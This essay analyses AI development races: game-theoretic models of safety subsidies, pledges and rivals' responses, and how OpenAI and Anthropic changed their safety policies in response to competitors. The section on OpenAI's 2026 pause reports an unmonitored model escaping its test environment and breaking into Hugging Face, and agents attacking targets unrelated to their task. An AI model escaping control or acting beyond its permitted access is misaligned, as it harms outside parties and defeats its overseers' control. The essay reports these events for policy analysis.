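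That advice fits ordinary technologies better than catastrophic ones. The model measures outcomes by the developers' earnings. The 2019 paper finds similar results when developers share the setback, but unsafe development that is worthwhile by that measure could still do more harm than good once harm to the public is counted. Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophic harm is also a reason for more caution.

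The effect of a reward may also depend on who receives it. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model the same race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behavior is much less common on these networks than when everyone has the same number of rivals. The simulations suggest that a regulator could change the behavior of the whole population by influencing a small, well-connected minority. This is a reason to choose recipients partly by how many others imitate them, although the choice may make little difference among the leading AI developers, who are few and watch one another closely.

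### When a reward for warnings provokes rivals

Rewarding safe conduct can still backfire if the conduct reveals a developer's progress to its rivals. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a developer that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. If it publishes a warning, others can protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced systems, so a rival may conclude that the developer is ahead and speed up.

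Suppose that 60% of developers with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is at least 50%. A rival's acceleration costs an advanced developer 2 and a less advanced one 1. The cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Ding's formulas then give these results as the benefit of reporting, including any subsidy, doubles:

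| Benefit of reporting | Advanced developers that report | Less advanced developers that report | Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 50% |

There are twice as many warnings, and each is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. In both rows, half of the developers that report are advanced. A funder that tracked only the number and quality of the warnings would therefore think the subsidy had worked perfectly.

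Whether total risk rises depends on how much each warning helps. If protective action lowers the probability of an accident by 10 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 25, a warning in the first row lowers risk by 3.75 points on average, while one in the second row raises it by 2.5 points.

Without a subsidy, this can't happen in Ding's model if the developer's only reason to report is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too. It would report only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster rival. A subsidy gives the developer another reason to report, so it may do so even when the danger is greater. Ding finds that a subsidy lowers accident risk only when the developer has little to lose from an accident, and that even then the subsidy should be limited.

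A funder could reduce the problem by paying for confidential reports to the people who can fix the danger. In Ding's model, adding a confidential reporting channel sharply reduces the chance that each public warning provokes the rival, because some advanced developers report privately instead.

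## Adding a cautious developer or slowing one down: economic models from 2026

A funder can create a new careful developer or persuade an existing one to slow down, instead of subsidizing developers that already compete. Three economic models from 2026 predict different responses from rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that a credible promise to go slower can benefit the developer that makes it, because its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what else they could lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower slows down only after it catches up with the leader.

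### A fixed budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that its AGI causes a disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

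Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. More resources make AGI safer when the number of firms is below a critical level, where firms expect to gain from AGI. Above that level, firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and more resources make it more dangerous. Dziuda explains in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm gains nothing by staying out of the race, because a rival's disaster would hurt it too.

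A simplified version, with invented formulas, shows how this can happen. Each of N developers has resources R and puts a share y of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of R·y per year, and if it gets there first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability y. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs every developer 1, and they all discount the future at 5% a year. If each rival chooses a speed share of z, a developer's expected payoff is

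[y(1 − 2y) − (N − 1)z²]/[δ + y + (N − 1)z], where δ = 0.05/R

Finding the best y and then setting z = y gives

(3N − 1)y² − (N − 1 − 4δ)y − δ = 0

Since the developers all choose the same y, it is also the probability that AGI ends in disaster:

| Developers | Risk with R = 0.1 | Risk with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 28.4% |

The critical number of developers here is three. Two developers each want AGI soon, and with few resources they neglect safety to shorten a long wait. More resources shorten the wait anyway, so they can take more care. With five developers, each would prefer that AGI came later. The likely disaster is far off when they have few resources, but with more resources a rival will soon reach AGI whatever any one developer does, so holding back achieves less.

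Splitting the resources of the two richer developers among five raises risk from 21% to 28%. In this example, the number of developers affects risk much more than their resources do.

### Promises and cautious entrants

Suppose one of the two richer developers binds itself to a speed share of 15% instead of 21%. Its rival's best response is to cut its own share to 19%, because the race is less urgent. Total risk falls from 21% to 17%, and both developers expect to be better off. But once the rival has slowed down, the first developer would like to raise its share to 20%, so the promise works only if it is hard to break.

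If the developer promised to go down to 10%, total risk would fall to 14%, but the developer would be worse off than if it had promised nothing. A funder could pay for this extra restraint, which would probably be a better use of money than a grant to help the same developer catch up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, the project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. In the simplified version, the safer route is the more reliable benefit. Suppose a public project has the same resources as each private developer and puts 5% of its resources into speed. If it joins two private developers, they raise their speed shares from 20.8% to 21.5%, but total risk still falls by about one percentage point because the public project sometimes wins. If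 it joins five, they lower their speed shares slightly, from 28.4% to 28.3%.

The reactions differ because two private developers expect to profit from AGI, and the newcomer might take that profit from them. When there are five, they expect AGI to hurt them on average, so they would welcome a safe winner. A government that wants its project to make private rivals more cautious therefore has a better chance when there are many of them, although the effect in this example is tiny.

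### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

An earlier paper, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, every developer chooses how powerful to make its system. More power improves a developer's chance of winning, but a disaster strikes everyone if any system exceeds an unknown limit. The risk depends only on the most powerful system, so a developer with a weaker one can raise it to the same level without adding danger. All developers therefore choose the same level, and the one that values winning most determines how high that level can be.

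In Polborn's main example, the probability of disaster in the safest equilibrium is

1/[1 + N²(1 + v/N)/((N − 1)·a·v)]

where v is the value of victory to the most eager developer, on a scale where a disaster costs 1, and a measures how decisive a small advantage is. With v = 0.1 and a = 30, risk is 42% with two developers, 32% with five and 21% with ten. In a larger field, a little extra power is less likely to decide who wins, but a disaster is just as bad for each developer.

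A cautious newcomer would probably not stay cautious in this model if it wanted to win. It could still make the race safer, simply by making the field more crowded. The 2026 result differs partly because firms there have to take resources away from safety to go faster, and because spreading a fixed pool among more firms leaves each with less. (In the Armstrong race, the effect of adding teams depended on what they knew about one another.)

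### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the world before a developer would accept it. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research throughout a dangerous "takeoff" period, in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Safety research continues at a fixed rate, so a slower developer has more time to learn about safety before reaching each level of capability.

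Call the value of a month V: the amount by which one more month of delay lowers a developer's cumulative hazard, which is its monthly danger added up over the whole period. With N equal developers, each contributes one Nth of the total danger, so moving a month faster adds only V/N to it. The developer gains in two ways:

- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate r.
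- It improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N.

Here κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If the prize is Π and each developer also has a business worth B that survives if there is no disaster, then π = Π/(Π + N·B). Setting the added danger equal to the two gains and multiplying by N gives

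V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A racing developer speeds up if a month of delay is worth less than the threshold on the right-hand side. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, nobody gains a head start and the industry takes all of the danger into account, so the threshold is only r.

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% probability of catastrophe.

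Adding developers raises the hurdle. Two developers devote 11% of their compute to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. Four devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%. Gan also considers what happens if each new developer brings its own fixed amount of danger. The hurdle can then fall as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

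These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend 50% on research and chose κ to match, so the 50% is not a prediction. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, but no value of κ reproduces the assumed race when the probability is below about 12%.

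### When one developer holds back alone

If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when Π/B is smaller. With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three the prize has to be worth more than three times each developer's other business, and with five more than 15 times.

The condition reflects two effects of a rival's improved chance of winning. The rival has a reason to speed up because, with three or more equal developers, each starts with a chance below 50%, and a head start shifts the odds more when they are closer to even. The rival also has a reason to slow down because it has more to lose in a disaster, and this matters more when the prize is large. Suppose a rival's chance rises from 33% to 40%. The proportional gain from one more month's head start rises by about 3% if the prize is as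 large as the rival's other business, but falls by about 6% if the prize is ten times as large.

In the calibration, Π/B is exactly 3, so the rivals don't react to a very small slowdown. They do react to a large one:

| Research share of the developer that holds back | Rivals' research share | Total risk | Total risk if everyone follows the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
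| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the developer's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, total risk would have been about 61%, so their reaction accounts for about four of the 18 percentage points. The developer also finishes about four years after its rivals and wins the prize only about 1% of the time. A funder who wants a careful developer to stay influential would have to choose a much milder limit.

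Developers can also remove the incentive to race by sharing all their capability research. If they all published it immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication levels the field much less, because developers release findings late and keep some private. If only a careful leader publishes its methods, it gives up its own secrets without learning its rivals'.

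### What the White House Accord leaves out

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a test of whether common commitments can slow a race without limiting speed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
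- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text leaves open turning these steps into law. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

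None of these steps changes the racing hurdle, so Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race. It could still make development safer, but developers in the model respond to better safety by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, total risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, the developers raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and risk falls only to 66%. A law that made the four layers compulsory would not change this response.

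The model doesn't account for how well the auditors will do their job. An audit that delayed the release of a dangerous AI model would limit speed in practice, even though the accord sets no speed limit. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from it about one another's progress.

### A leader that waits for its follower

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and can't change it if a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

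Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Suppose that the risk of disaster is a constant λ per period whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If two equal firms both slow from top speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and avoids the risk λ. A firm that slows down against a rival that never will gives up (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. This leads to three cases:

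- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent restraint is not an equilibrium between equal firms.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is.

In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower races, while the leader slows to speed g if it is level with safety research and stops if it is somewhat ahead of it. The follower has no safety reason to slow down, because it adds no danger while it is behind. If it catches up with the leader before safety research does, both firms wait for safety research and then advance with it. Helping the follower speed up therefore needn't end the pause.

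Closing the gap can even be what persuades the leader to wait. Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 per period and λ = 0.9, which puts the example in the middle case. A leader that is level with safety research compares two payoffs, measured relative to its current profits. Racing forever is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Slowing to speed g is worth

1/3 + (1/15)·e^(−6G)

where G is the follower's distance behind the leader and e is the base of natural logarithms. Slowing is better only if G is below about 0.29. The leader's reward for waiting is that its rival will show restraint once they are level, and this reward arrives sooner when the gap is small.

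A funder who cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 would therefore turn a permanent race, with a 59% chance of disaster in the first period alone, into one with no risk. In the Armstrong race, by contrast, narrowing the lead made the leader less careful.

The benefit depends on each firm expecting the other to show restraint. In this example, a leader that expects its follower to race forever races too, whatever the gap between them. Slow detection of cheating can also remove the benefit. In this example, restraint between two evenly matched firms breaks down if detection takes longer than about 0.6 periods.

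In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology. Once one firm stops, only the other can create further danger. That firm will also stop if the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, so a visible halt by one firm can end the race. But this requires each firm to trust that its rival is rational. If both firms think their rival is too likely to be one that would never stop, they race until disaster strikes.

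### Letting a rival take the first risk

A rival may also wait to see what happens to another developer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can deploy a new AI system immediately or test it privately first. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and because the firms use similar technology, each also learns something from the other's deployment.

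If private testing is poor, a firm may hold back and wait to see what happens when its rival deploys. A careful developer's restraint might then leave the rival to go first. If private testing tells a firm more than its rival's deployment would, the rival's early deployment makes the firm more eager to deploy early too, for fear of missing out. In that case, a careful developer that held back could make its rival less eager to deploy early.

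Choi and colleagues also find that firms are more likely to deploy early when their technologies are more alike. Getting ahead of a rival is worth more if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. A firm with a safe system then faces a safe competitor 80% of the time if the risks are independent, but always does if the risks are identical. Giving a laggard the leader's AI model to build on could therefore make both firms more eager to deploy early, apart from its effect on the gap between them. Choi and colleagues' economic model is less informative about irreversible disasters, because its firms can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

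### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about who creates the danger and when rivals can respond:

| Model | Source of danger | Response to a developer that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firm that reaches AGI first | Rivals slow down if the promise is credible |
| Gan | Every developer | Rivals slow down if the prize is large enough, and otherwise speed up |
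| Fudenberg and Koh | The most advanced firm | The follower races until it is level, and may then slow down |

Suppose a careful developer is behind and decides to slow down. In Gan's model, this directly reduces the danger, because every developer contributes to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it does not directly reduce the danger, and it may make the leader less willing to wait, because the laggard will take longer to catch up. A funder who asks a laggard to slow down therefore needs to know whether the laggard's own systems are already dangerous.

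The models also differ on whether fear of disaster restrains developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy. Every player faces the same loss no matter who deploys, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first. Fear restrains a developer only if the developer believes that holding back makes disaster less likely, and it has little reason to believe this if it expects a rival to take the same risk a few months later.

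## What AI developers have done when a rival gained or lost ground

The models differ on how a developer responds when a rival pulls ahead, falls behind or slows down, so it helps to look at what real developers have promised and done. That evidence is thin, because no episode has a comparison case showing what would have happened otherwise. Companies announce their releases but seldom say which tests they skipped, so outsiders can judge effort more easily than risk.

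### OpenAI's promise to help a careful leader

The most generous promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it worried about a race late in AGI development that left no time for precautions.

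A laggard that kept this promise would help a careful leader more than most of the subsidies in the models would. In the Stafford race, the danger comes from a capable laggard that would rather gamble than lose. If it joined the leader, it would have no reason to gamble, and the leader would have one less rival to outrun. But the laggards most likely to keep such a promise are those that don't greatly mind losing, and they are the least likely to gamble even without it.

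OpenAI has since moved away from the idea. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles leave out the promise, although the Charter was still on its website in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring, a position that is hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first.

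By September 2026, OpenAI may have fallen behind a safety-focused rival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI was still competing, but this doesn't show that it broke its promise to stand aside, because nobody has established that AGI was close enough or that Anthropic qualifies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Because the promise's conditions are so vague, a funder shouldn't count on rivals standing aside for the developer it supports.

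### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Other promises do the opposite and allow a developer to relax its rules if a rival is careless. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

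Whether OpenAI raises total risk by loosening its safeguards in response to a rival depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and loosening the safeguards on OpenAI's system raises its chance from 2% to 5%. If either system could escape its developer's control independently of the other, total risk rises from 11.8% to 14.5%. But if the danger is that terrorists will misuse whichever system has the weakest protection, they will use the rival's either way, and total risk stays at 10%. The clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control.

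The clause may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework on 1 September, and it links to the framework's April 2025 announcement. If OpenAI uses the clause, outsiders should find out, because the company has promised to say so.

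Anthropic has gone further in tying its promises to what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July and was still in force in early December, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others race ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

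Anthropic now separates the safety measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. An appendix sets out what it will do in particular competitive situations. The first two rows below apply only to very advanced models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress.

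| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
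| A close rival has weak safety measures | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing if its own models needed to be safer |

The first row resembles the Armstrong race, in which a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger. If a funder helps a careless laggard catch up with Anthropic, the first promise lapses. The second doesn't replace it, because that one applies only if no developer near the frontier is careless. If the laggard is careful and can prove it, the second promise applies instead. So under this policy, the effect of closing the gap depends on the laggard's safety measures.

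However, Anthropic wants clear evidence about its rivals before either of the first two promises applies, and it admits that it will often have too little information to be sure. A careful rival that keeps its safety work secret might therefore have the same effect on Anthropic as a careless one.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized Anthropic for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the change, which is good evidence that competition can weaken a careful developer's promises. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while less careful ones moved on, "has not yet arisen", so the expectation of careless rivals was enough to prompt the change. Weaker promises don't necessarily mean weaker precautions, however. The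 new policy also introduced public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a plan for outside experts to review them, so the net effect on risk is unclear.

### Google catches up, and China works around chip limits

The best-known case of a leader being caught is OpenAI's "code red". Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's models on many public tests. About two weeks later, Altman told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

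OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 looks like that of the leader in the lottery, who works harder when the laggard gets closer. But OpenAI took much of the extra effort from its other projects, so total effort may have risen by less than the alarm suggested. OpenAI also couldn't have built a new model from nothing in three weeks, so Gemini 3 probably affected when and how it finished GPT-5.2 more than whether it built the model at all. In the Armstrong race, a leader in this position cuts its precautions, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether OpenAI did.

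US chip controls are a case of holding the laggards back. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip with slower connections that met the original limits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of these chips, and its engineers reorganized the training so the slow connections mattered less. Che and Gale described this kind of substitution, in which a contestant short of one input uses more of another. The controls changed how DeepSeek worked, but the case doesn't show whether DeepSeek tried harder overall than it would have with better chips, and it provides little evidence about safety.

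### OpenAI's pause after its own accident

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

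OpenAI now requires more monitoring of its most capable models in training, which adds roughly 20% to the compute it needs. With a fixed budget, it could do about 17% less training. Few developers have quantified how much a precaution slows them down, so this is rare real-world evidence of the trade-off between safety and performance. The requirement also came at a bad time for OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had forced it to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

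If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI was a capable laggard that became more careful at some cost to its speed. The Stafford race model predicts that a laggard with a strong aversion to losing will become less careful. But in that model everyone knows the danger from the start, whereas OpenAI had just learned that its systems were more dangerous than it thought. Carrying on as before after the accident could also have damaged its business. And the pause was short, with Astra launched by early September. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that an accident can slow a developer down than that falling behind doesn't make a developer speed up.

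### A leader asks everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since roughly the summer. His second was that the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

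Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how advanced systems go wrong. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the danger. In Gan's terms, Amodei believes a month's delay has become more valuable, which should make developers more willing to wait.

His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
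- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its rivals. He describes this step as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's models partly support him, because restraint in these models often breaks down when firms can't detect cheating quickly.

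Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, initially responded favorably. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. But a company gives up almost nothing by agreeing in public. Altman also qualified his support, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, by backing outside auditors and shared standards but saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation.

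Trent suspects that the proposal protects Anthropic's position, and calls it a moat. A shared slowdown tends to favor the leader, because it can reduce the danger while preserving the leader's advantage. Amodei says that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his motives harder to judge, but a limit that favors the leader could still benefit everyone else.

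There is one sign of rivals following Anthropic's example. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that the company was starting to work with four outside organizations on checks of its models' alignment and safeguards, two months after Anthropic had committed to a similar step. Anthropic's commitment may have sped up OpenAI's decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had recently lost control of a model, and the White House Accord had encouraged outside checks in the meantime. Altman had also been discussing a pause coordinated with rival labs before Amodei's essay appeared.

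### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic then slowed down on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Nolan describes a delay of at least six weeks, meant to improve the model's alignment and make it harder to steal. Amodei said no accident had prompted the decision.

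Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this kind of direct shift of effort from speed to safety. The shift is also more informative than a promise, because Anthropic gives up work on building models whether or not its rivals do the same.

As a second measure, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model. If a new generation would otherwise take 180 days, and the wait can't overlap with other useful work, 14 days makes the cycle about 8% longer and 90 days makes it 50% longer. The effect of the 14-day wait could easily be close to zero,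 since researchers can plan around it.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They had probably started preparing it before they knew of Anthropic's delay, so it is weak evidence that they were reacting to it. It is much too early to tell whether rivals will use the six weeks to catch up, and the economic models give conflicting predictions.

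Investors didn't punish the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7% when the market opened. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that shareholders will force a careful company to race, but investors may have been reacting to rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### Does a careful developer at the frontier slow the race?

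Funders who back a safety-focused developer usually hope it will change how its rivals behave. Anthropic is the main test of this hope. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it and supply it with computing power, even though Google competes with it directly. Investors want a return, so their support also gives Anthropic a reason to compete in the commercial race it hopes to make safer.

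*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest argument for taking part. A careful developer can publish safety techniques that others adopt and show that responsible practices are affordable. It also competes for staff. When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell those companies why. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the whole process a "race to the top".

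OpenAI made a similar case years earlier, writing in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. Two companies have thus cited safety as a reason to join the race, and they now compete with each other. Each new careful developer may improve standards but also adds a competitor, a weakness in the argument that is hard to see when only one developer makes it.

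The mechanism Amodei describes is absent from the contest models, where rivals respond to a developer's strength or speed and don't copy its good practices. The closest is the work by Han and colleagues, in which developers tend to imitate whoever does best. If a safety practice helps a company recruit, rivals can adopt it out of self-interest, so it can spread without anyone winning the race. But the evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

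Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once. By trying to build the most advanced AI, it encourages others to do the same, and he thinks the safety standards it spreads are still badly inadequate. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argue it has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself without human guidance. Amodei says this process has begun at Anthropic and elsewhere, but we can't tell from that how much later it would have begun without Anthropic.

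Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example can improve what other companies do. They disagree about which effect is larger and whether the improved standards are good enough. The embedded evaluators and the staff transfers are examples of the benefit, but they don't show how large either effect is, because no one can compare today's industry with one in which Anthropic never existed.

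Amodei concedes that a careful company can still raise standards when it isn't in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic to settle for second place, which might preserve much of its influence while speeding up the field less. That plan may have a drawback, because in the Armstrong race a strong second-place developer makes the leader cut corners. Its merits would depend partly on which company led and how it reacted to a close rival.
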